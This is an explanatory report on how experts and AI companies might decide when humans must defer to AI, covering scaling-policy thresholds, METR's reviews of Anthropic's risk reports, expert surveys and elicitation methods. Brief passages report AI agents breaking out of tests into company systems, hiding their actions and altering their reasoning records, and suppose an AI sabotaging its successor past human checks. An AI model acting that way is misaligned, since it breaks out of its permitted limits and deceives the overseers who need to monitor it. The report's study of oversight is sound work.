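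The threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two conditions, according to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026. First, the company must observe or expect improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's contribution to the research must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

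The condition about causes can be read in two ways. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times its earlier level. Some readers could count that as a doubling plausibly due to AI, while others could object that AI alone didn't double the pace.

Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and in 2026 that decision depended heavily on interpretation. Its public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read hedged that conclusion by calling a speedup of more than double plausible, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July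 models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the research is heading. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

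Crossing the threshold mostly obliges Anthropic to explain more. In its February risk report, Anthropic accepted that its later reports would have to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its models could not automate research. Anthropic's policy is also voluntary and changes often. Three versions took effect between late April and early July 2026, so an expert who refers to "Anthropic's threshold" should name the version.

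The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" when its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, shown either by an AI that does research better than any human or by several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides under the oversight of a board committee.

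The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the other when AI could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. When AI reaches either level, the framework calls for stronger security and a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, including before large-scale internal use. Google's own governance bodies review the response.

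These definitions differ enough that a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. A doubling of progress meets Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower one, but it is far below the fivefold pace at which OpenAI would stop. All of them measure what AI contributes to research, but none measures whether people can still check the results, and the necessity of deferring to AI also depends on that.

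### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has also asked its employees whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a leading company already uses expert elicitation in such decisions. It turned to surveys partly because its newer models were passing nearly all its automated tests.

In November 2025, Anthropic asked 18 employees who used its coding tool heavily about Claude Opus 4.5. None thought the model could fully take over an entry-level research or engineering job. The median respondent reported being twice as productive with AI, and the mean was over three times. In *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant didn't believe these numbers, given how far people had overestimated AI's help in METR's trial.

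The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, had 16 respondents and played a larger part in Anthropic's risk assessment. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it was Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research, and therefore that the risk was very low. The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

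Five of the 16 participants gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

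METR's other criticisms would apply to any survey about deference:

- "Below 50%" is too wide. If all 15 people had meant 40%, the survey would have produced the same headline as if they had all meant 1%. METR suggests adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. From the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think the company put strong pressure on them, but people may still feel pushed towards the reassuring answer.
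- The survey began by telling staff that it was a main input to deciding whether a stricter set of safeguards applied. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and the report should have described what access they had to the model and for how long.
- People are poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their own work, and METR doubts even more that they can judge how far better tools could push a model they have barely used.

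METR also disputed what Anthropic inferred from the answers. Even if a model can't replace a researcher, progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. A survey about deference has the same problem if it asks only when AI could replace human researchers, because people may lose the ability to check AI's work well before then.

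METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

In Anthropic's April 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so this time. It is hard to know which of the two results to trust. Some respondents may have misread the question. A follow-up conversation would correct that, but so would testing the wording beforehand, which would also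 avoid questioning only the people who gave the inconvenient answer.

### Whether people can still check

The measurements so far are about AIs. Whether deferring to AI is necessary depends equally on the people overseeing it, and the evidence about those people is mostly qualitative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that overseeing AI systems was getting harder.

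In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. It thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

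METR's finding bears more directly on the necessity threshold than any other evidence here. If the models' limited ability keeps the risk down, every improvement in them reduces the margin of safety, and nobody knows how much is left. If safeguards kept the risk down instead, better models would be a problem only once they could beat the safeguards, and a developer could test for that. The finding suggests that a developer that keeps improving its models without strengthening its safeguards could lose effective control to its AIs before they are trustworthy enough to have it. It doesn't show that people will have to defer, because Anthropic could strengthen its safeguards or stop improving its models.

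| Measure | What it says about necessity | What it says about sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months) | AIs are taking on longer pieces of work, which may be harder to check. It doesn't test the checking. | AIs do well at technical work that software can score. It says little about judgement and nothing about scheming. |
| Epoch's test on its own work (no model met the employee standard) | Very little, since a developer may have to defer to AIs with poor judgement. | Current models probably fall short of the research judgement that deference needs. |
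| Share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude (26%) | The company relies more on AI each month, but people still supervise. | Claude can complete many research tasks under supervision. Unsupervised quality is unknown. |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic (about twice the earlier rate) | Developers have less time to prepare between capability levels. People have not yet held the pace below a doubling. | AI helps a great deal with research that people direct. |
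| Company thresholds (Anthropic says it has met its own) | A warning that time is getting short. None of them covers whether people can check the work. | Full automation comes close to the capability that deference needs, but leaves out trustworthiness. |
| Anthropic's staff surveys (16 to 18 people each) | Almost nothing, because the key question was about replacing staff. | An entry-level researcher is a far lower standard than the top experts whom Redwood has in mind. |
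| METR's October review (low risk, mainly because of limited capabilities) | Control may weaken as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. | Nobody could yet confidently rule out misalignment, so the case for trusting the models is incomplete. |

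## What surveys and joint statements already show

No published survey seems to have asked experts at what level of AI capability humans must defer to AI. The closest surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is, when powerful AI will arrive, whether to slow its development, or which decisions people should keep for themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring panel, LEAP, covers AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff on whether a model could replace a researcher.

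*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and how best to address each one. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now. Even this survey would not cover deference to AI. People cite existing surveys as evidence of what experts think about deferring to AI, but most of those surveys support much weaker conclusions.

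### What AI safety leaders expect

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small event for leading figures in work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. In February its organizers surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

| Question | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
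| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 |

The respondents agreed far more about timing than about risk. The lowest risk estimate was 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

These numbers don't measure whether respondents think humans will have to defer to AI. Someone may put the risk at 50% because she expects people to hand control to untrustworthy AIs, or because she expects them to insist on checking work they no longer understand. In written comments, one respondent thought competition would lead somebody to build superintelligence and couldn't see how humans would keep control of it. Another expected ceding control to go badly whatever the alignment method, but thought people could avoid ceding it. The first accepts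 much of the argument that deference will become necessary and the second rejects it, but both could have given the same probability.

Anyone who already thinks that developers will have to defer to AI at about the level of AGI can use the survey's AGI dates as a rough timescale. The dates are probably too late for this purpose, because the survey's definition of AGI included physical jobs.

The attendees came closest to discussing deference in memos they wrote for the event. One debate the organizers highlighted was whether automated alignment research is "a plan or a prediction". Some attendees treated it as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed in any useful way from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while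 others thought current models are misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable. Nobody counted the people on each side of either debate, so the memos show that leaders in the field are split on full deference but not how evenly.

When asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more money and people, only 15% of respondents named technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Many respondents may have put more hope in getting developers more time than in making AIs fit to defer to. Or they may have thought technical research was already well funded, as one respondent reported answering mainly by what was most neglected.

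### Who was missing

One critic objected that the organizers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and then presented the result as the opinion of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic guessed that this circle represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

The organizers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, but they thought the memos had mattered less than the critic supposed. Soon after the memo platform opened, attendees' votes decided which memos got attention, and some that the organizers had highlighted did poorly. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading any memos. This is a reasonable defense against the charge that the organizers steered the answers, but it does little to address the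 complaint about invitations.

A second critic listed the groups that such an event might miss:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned against building superintelligence
- campaigners for a pause
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AIs and institutions interact
- Anthropic's staff, who tend to be more favorable to racing ahead

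The critic judged diversity by whether the organizers had invited each group's strongest opponents of the consensus view. One attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented.

These gaps matter more for deference than for most questions, because the first two groups are the likeliest to say that nobody should build AIs that powerful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the well-represented circle thinks deference will become necessary and 20% of everybody else does. If the circle makes up 30% of the field, the share for the whole field is

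0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%

A survey of the circle alone would report a large majority for what is really a minority view.

Broader surveys give different answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The Summit's median was five times as high. The 2023 survey's results also varied greatly with wording, and its questions were not identical to the Summit's. Its respondents were very different too, since it went to anyone who had published at leading AI venues.

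*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a still larger survey, which asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that the existential threat was not what worried them most. This doesn't directly contradict the other surveys, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. But it suggests that most AI researchers haven't spent much time on the question of when humans should defer to AI, so surveying them about it would collect many first impressions.

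People can also decline a survey because they object to what its questions assume. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because it assumed that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence. A survey that assumes deference to AI will become necessary could likewise lose the people who disagree, leaving a sample in which nearly everyone accepts the assumption.

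Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of AI safety researchers support handover is much less well supported than any of these survey results. She based it on conversations in San Francisco and published writing such as Scott Alexander's, so it is an informal impression, not a count of answers to a fixed question. It also depends on her broad definition of handoverism. She may be right that the view is common, but her figure is not a reliable estimate of how common it is.

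### Interviews about automating AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the study that comes closest to asking for a threshold. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed the 25 researchers who accepted, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other firms. The interviewers asked which milestones would show that AI was greatly accelerating AI research, and about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

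Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. These counts may understate agreement, because someone who didn't bring up a worry in a 40-to-60-minute conversation may still share it.

Coding ability was the most common milestone, with eight mentions. A professor in China suggested 10,000 lines of generated code without an error. A company researcher suggested a time horizon of 40 hours and thought reaching it might take five more doublings. Public models now reach 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, and at the current rate they would reach 40 in about two months. The researcher proposed the milestone as a sign that AI progress was speeding up, not as a point at which people should stop checking AI's work. But anyone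 who had set a deference threshold in the same units would have had to revise it quickly.

Another company researcher's milestones are much closer to a necessity threshold, because they concern what people can understand:

1. People can't understand how a model works at all.
2. The model no longer reasons in steps that people can read.
3. It achieves things that it couldn't explain to people even if it tried its best, just as nobody could explain a current language model to a ten-year-old.

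At the third stage, people could still test whether the model's work succeeded, but they couldn't judge it by following the reasoning. This would be a serious problem for alignment research, where a test may come too late.

The researcher who suggested the 40-hour horizon also said that human time would no longer hold back progress once a model could evaluate its own answers. Epoch found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that AIs cannot yet fully do this in research. The professor in China expected that once AIs could run whole research cycles, people would be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". This prediction that companies will defer would hold even if deferring were unwise.

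The interviewees were divided on whether red lines are a good idea, and their objections apply equally to a deference threshold. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk it is meant to capture. "A time horizon of 200 hours" is easy to measure but is weak evidence of whether people can still find sabotage. "People can no longer check the work" describes the risk directly, but two experts could look at the same company and disagree about whether it was true. A company researcher worried that AI might pass any line drawn today without much happening, in which case the line would only have blocked useful progress. Almost all the interviewees supported more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

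Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen one skeptical argument after another turn out to be false. Some academics replied that companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. They also admitted that academics face pressure, and one said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". In an intelligence explosion, AIs design better AIs, which design still better ones faster, until people are no longer needed. Because the two groups differ so much, the result of a survey on deference could depend mainly on how many people it included from each. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had already looked for the sources of such differences.

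The study has limits that Field and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Only one in seven of the people they invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional connections. A single researcher sorted the answers into themes, and the team used Claude to classify people's positions for the charts. Some results also depend on how the answers are counted. In the summary, 17 of 25 participants expect companies to keep research-capable AIs increasingly to themselves, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear view expect this. The expectation is common on either count, and if it is right, outsiders will find it hard to see whether anyone at a company is still checking the AIs' work.

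The specialists disagreed even before the recent progress in AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but such views met more opposition than the interviewer had expected.

### Support for slowing down

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Citing this result as expert consensus would require checking the original questionnaire, because the answers to such a question depend heavily on who received it and what the alternatives were.

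In earlier surveys, AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, about 35% of respondents wanted slower progress, about 35% wanted faster progress and 27% were happy with the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". When the UCL team asked researchers whether companies should develop AI as fast as possible, four in ten were against it and 29% were for it, Tech Brew (2025) reported. But someone can oppose developing AI as fast as possible without wanting to slow down. Opinion may well have moved towards caution since 2023, given what AI can now do, but these surveys can't measure the change because their respondents and questions differed.

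The conditions attached to a proposal affect people's answers even more than its wording does. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, users of an online forum agreed or disagreed with a series of proposals. An immediate global pause got the strongest support, while a unilateral pause got almost none. Anyone could vote, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general think, but it shows that the same people reversed their answer once the pause no longer bound everybody. A survey that asked only about "a pause" would have mixed the two answers together.

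Support for slowing down is also weak evidence that someone opposes deference. Redwood Research, for example, wants more time, but also wants a plan for deferring to AI if that time isn't available. If 55% of researchers want a slowdown, some of them may think deference is never acceptable, while others may think it is inevitable unless governments act soon. To distinguish these views, surveyors would have to ask people who favor a slowdown what they would do if nobody else slowed down.

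### Risk limits and nuclear weapons

Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience in national security, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey, and two of the report's writers work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

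The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead states that 33% of respondents expect this to happen. That is a different claim, because if all 111 respondents had answered 33%, none of them would have expected it. Someone who read only the press release would think that two thirds of these experts weren't worried, but 87% put the probability at 10% or more.

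Respondents also estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and said how much risk of one they would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That figure includes people whose estimate equaled their limit, so fewer may consider the risk too high. A question about the necessity threshold also needs both an estimate and a personal limit, and this survey shows that busy officials are willing to give them.

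The result doesn't show what respondents would do about the risk. A respondent who expects a 10% risk and would accept 5% could want slower development or stricter supervision. She would want to defer to AI only if she thought this would lower the risk, and respondents weren't asked whether it would. The same is true of an international study of 272 experts described by MIT Sloan, which put catastrophic risks from AI far above the levels people normally tolerate.

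One question did concern human checks, specifically whether operators could detect a problem, step in and restore safe behavior if an AI agent went beyond its limits. Of the respondents, 48% answered that "it depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. The first answer is a good reason to describe a developer's safeguards in any question about deference. Otherwise, many experts will either refuse to name a capability level or imagine safeguards of their own. The respondents answered before the public disclosure, in late July and August, that AI agents had broken out of their tests and into real companies' systems, so they might be more pessimistic now.

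Almost all respondents (96%) said that people, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command and communication systems. This is the clearest rejection of handing a decision to AI in any of these surveys. It concerns a specific action, and respondents didn't have to agree on how capable AI is or will become.

The nuclear specialists in the survey recognized that an AI can make a decision in practice even when a person formally makes it. When they ranked the risks to nuclear weapon systems, 62% put wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included people's tendency to trust a machine when short of time. Of all respondents, 39% listed people gradually ceding agency to AI as a top threat to national security. Respondents also ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command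 as the greatest military risk. Redwood Research describes the same pressure and treats it as a reason to prepare to defer, whereas these officials want to resist it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that agreeing on which actions should be off-limits may be more urgent than agreeing on how much risk to accept. This makes sense for a nuclear launch, which is a single event that everyone would recognize. But building the next AI model takes thousands of small steps, and none of them is obviously the one a person must take. Experts could all agree that "humans must decide whether to build a more capable AI" and still disagree about how much of the supporting work they could leave to AI.

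### Agreement on keeping checks

Scientists who use AI in their work also want to keep control of it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2, a nonprofit that builds open AI models, found them through a network from its earlier surveys. Many welcomed help with processing data, writing code and routine paperwork. But they wanted to see how an agent reached its result and which files it opened, and to know who would be responsible for the finding. Ai2 concludes that scientists remain responsible for work they delegate, and that even a correct result may be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it.

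By that standard, deference is unacceptable in science. The interviews can't show whether it might become necessary, because they are about agents that do ordinary research, and a scientist who distrusts such an agent can do the work more slowly without it. Several interviewees check AI-generated answers against the original publications, but there would be no comparable source for checking a plan to align a superintelligence.

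The scientists disagreed more about the future. Some were excited about faster progress, and others had what Ai2 calls existential concern about the role of human scientists. One early-career biologist deliberately used less AI to learn skills worth teaching to students. If many people do the opposite, fewer of them will be able to check AI's work later. Mitchell and colleagues gave a similar warning about human overseers in general.

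*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports similar agreement on safety practices. Researchers sent 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society a list of 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and 51 of the experts replied. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting how people use them and deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

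Nearly everyone could support these practices because they add checks, and in 2023 no one had to weigh them against the risk of falling behind a rival that had automated its research. Even an expert who thinks deference to AI is inevitable would want all of them in place until it happens. The survey is good evidence that experts valued human checks, but not of when they would give them up.

### Joint statements by people who disagree

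On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives a slightly higher figure. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories agree that

- companies may be close to automating AI research,
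- there is a real risk that AI then improves faster than people can understand or control,
- competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and
- the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't ask for a slowdown or specify what should trigger one, how long it should last, who should decide, or what developers should do with the time.

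The last omission matters most for deference. Jan Leike, Boaz Barak and John Schulman all signed. Leike once led a program to have AIs do alignment research, Barak wants AI monitors to help people keep control, and Schulman proposed that AIs ask a person before any consequential step. All three could use more time, but for different purposes. A longer lead would let people either do more of the safety work themselves or prepare AIs trustworthy enough to take it over.

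The signatories' personal comments also differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race and said humanity must coordinate to slow it down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google argued more cautiously that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should be deliberate about introducing it. Schulman said he had signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. The statement probably attracted so many people because it asked only for the option to slow down. It is strong evidence that many people inside the companies see the lack of time as a problem governments could help solve. The lack of time is one of the main constraints that could make deference necessary.

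Two months later, a smaller but similarly mixed group published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, names Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as the lead author. His coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark. Since people from rival companies and some of their best-known critics now share that premise, experts who deny that deference is necessary will increasingly have to do so on other grounds. But the warning is equally compatible with stopping development, keeping AIs under human control or handing the work to them.

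At a briefing about the paper, Chan and his coauthor Sam Manning spoke mostly about present failures. Chan said companies often run their most powerful models internally with safeguards switched off, and that outsiders "can't trust them completely" to report on safety. Manning said the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. Investigators used AI tools to examine the agents' records, and Chan called these tools "super, super unreliable". Any plan to have AIs check other AIs, whether to keep people in control or to replace them, needs much better tools.

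## How to run a structured expert elicitation

Most surveys that people cite about AI risk asked each expert once and averaged the answers. A structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, and it also lets the experts find out why others disagree and change their minds. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the practice to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tried to standardize it in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. Ecologists, volcanologists and investment banks have used it since.

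Structured elicitations all follow roughly the same steps. An organizer chooses and briefs a panel of experts. The experts give private estimates, exchange reasons, and revise their estimates in private. An analyst then combines and reports the results. Because AI changes so fast, the panel then has to repeat the process. The main methods differ in how much the experts talk to each other and how they weight each expert's answers.

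### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Delphi, the oldest method, came out of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the first published account of it. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three defining features: experts answer anonymously, they see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the group's result is a statistic such as the final median. Nobody has to endorse the result, and a senior or talkative expert has little chance to dominate.

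Dalkey tested this in 1968 on paid students, who answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They then saw the group's median and quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half of the answers) and answered again. The group median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so when it changed, it moved in the right direction about 64% of the time, a modest gain. Agreement grew much faster than accuracy. People far from the median tended to move towards it almost regardless of what the true answer was, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, went further and called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

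The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts research the questions, give private estimates, see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator. They then give second private estimates, which an analyst averages. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the facilitator doesn't push for agreement.

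Discussion can make a group's estimate much more accurate. In one example, a panel estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish there were on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All the experts but one gave 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16, more than 70 times the true figure of 0.14. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. IDEA groups have also done well at predicting which research findings would replicate, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*.

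Roger Cooke's classical model deals with a different problem. Some experts are much better than others at judging how much they know. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would miss about one. She would have only a 7% chance of missing three or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The model uses a probability of this kind as each expert's accuracy score. It then multiplies the score by a measure of how informative her ranges are, because a range from 3% to 90% is likely to contain the truth but is nearly useless. The product determines her weight in the group's answer, and experts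 whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Experts can differ greatly in accuracy. In 33 studies Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Other research they cite found that peer rankings don't identify the accurate experts and that weighting experts by citations can give very inaccurate results. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, giving all the weight to two of the nine experts produced a combined answer with an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally.

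That comparison favors the model because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and checks them on the rest. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* describes such a test on 62 studies and presents it as clear support for performance weights, though its authors use the model themselves.

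Calibration questions for a panel on deference could cover the results of an evaluation that METR has finished but not published, or how much planted sabotage a company's reviewers caught in an unreleased test. An expert who did well on these would show that she knows the limits of her knowledge about current AI. Nobody knows whether that makes her a better judge of AIs that don't exist yet. Colson and Cooke themselves warn that readers will reject the weights if they don't believe the calibration questions measure the right skill.

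They also cite two limits on expert judgment. Expert judgment works best on things that are measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new chemical is to people. If an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, there may be no expertise in predicting it. The second limit is another reason to specify in the question how rivals and governments behave and leave the experts to judge the rest.

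The IDEA protocol looks like the best fit for a first panel on deference. Experts interpret the central terms so differently that discussing them is worth some risk of herding. The organizer can add a few calibration questions and publish both equal-weighted and performance-weighted results, without treating either weighting as decisive.

### A panel on AI and cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to estimate how a risk changes as AIs become more capable, a question similar in form to that of the deference threshold. They broke a ransomware attack on a smaller company into ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage the attack does. Experts estimated each factor on the assumption that the hardest task an AI could solve was a particular one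 from a benchmark of hacking tasks. With ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty, there were 50 questions.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts first answered in private, then met in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and then answered again in private. To combine the answers, the team simulated the attack many times, each time using one randomly chosen expert's estimates for all ten factors. This method keeps the experts' disagreement in the final result, where averaging would have hidden it.

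The answers showed several ways that even well-qualified experts can go wrong. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for a world without useful AI and gave a figure a third of its size. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's should arguably be less sure of them, but only some were. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of her ranges ran from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

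A panel on deference could split the risk into factors. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI at a given capability level would try to sabotage its successor, a 50% chance that human checks would miss the attempt, and a 40% chance that a missed attempt would end in catastrophe. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%. A colleague who agrees about everything except the checks, and gives them a 90% chance of failing, gets 7.2%. If the acceptable risk is 5%, only the colleague will say that human checks are no longer good enough. They now know that they disagree only about how often the checks fail, which someone could test by planting sabotage.

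Human panels are slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the team combined the estimates, the human panel's figure for how much AI increased the risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered simulated experts promising. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also explores them, mentions an earlier study in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with people's and skewed positive.

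Simulated experts are a poor choice for this subject. Five characters played by one model share the same training, so their agreement means little. Letting AIs determine when people must defer to AIs is also already a form of deference. Simulated experts could still help find unclear wording before the human experts see the questions.

### Choosing the panel

Nobody has ever fully deferred to AI, and the relevant knowledge is scattered. People who test AI models know something about whether reviewers catch sabotage. Managers at AI companies know how much human checks slow research down. Diplomats and arms-control specialists may know best whether a rival would agree to stop. The workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates of AI risk need experts who know both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people are rare.

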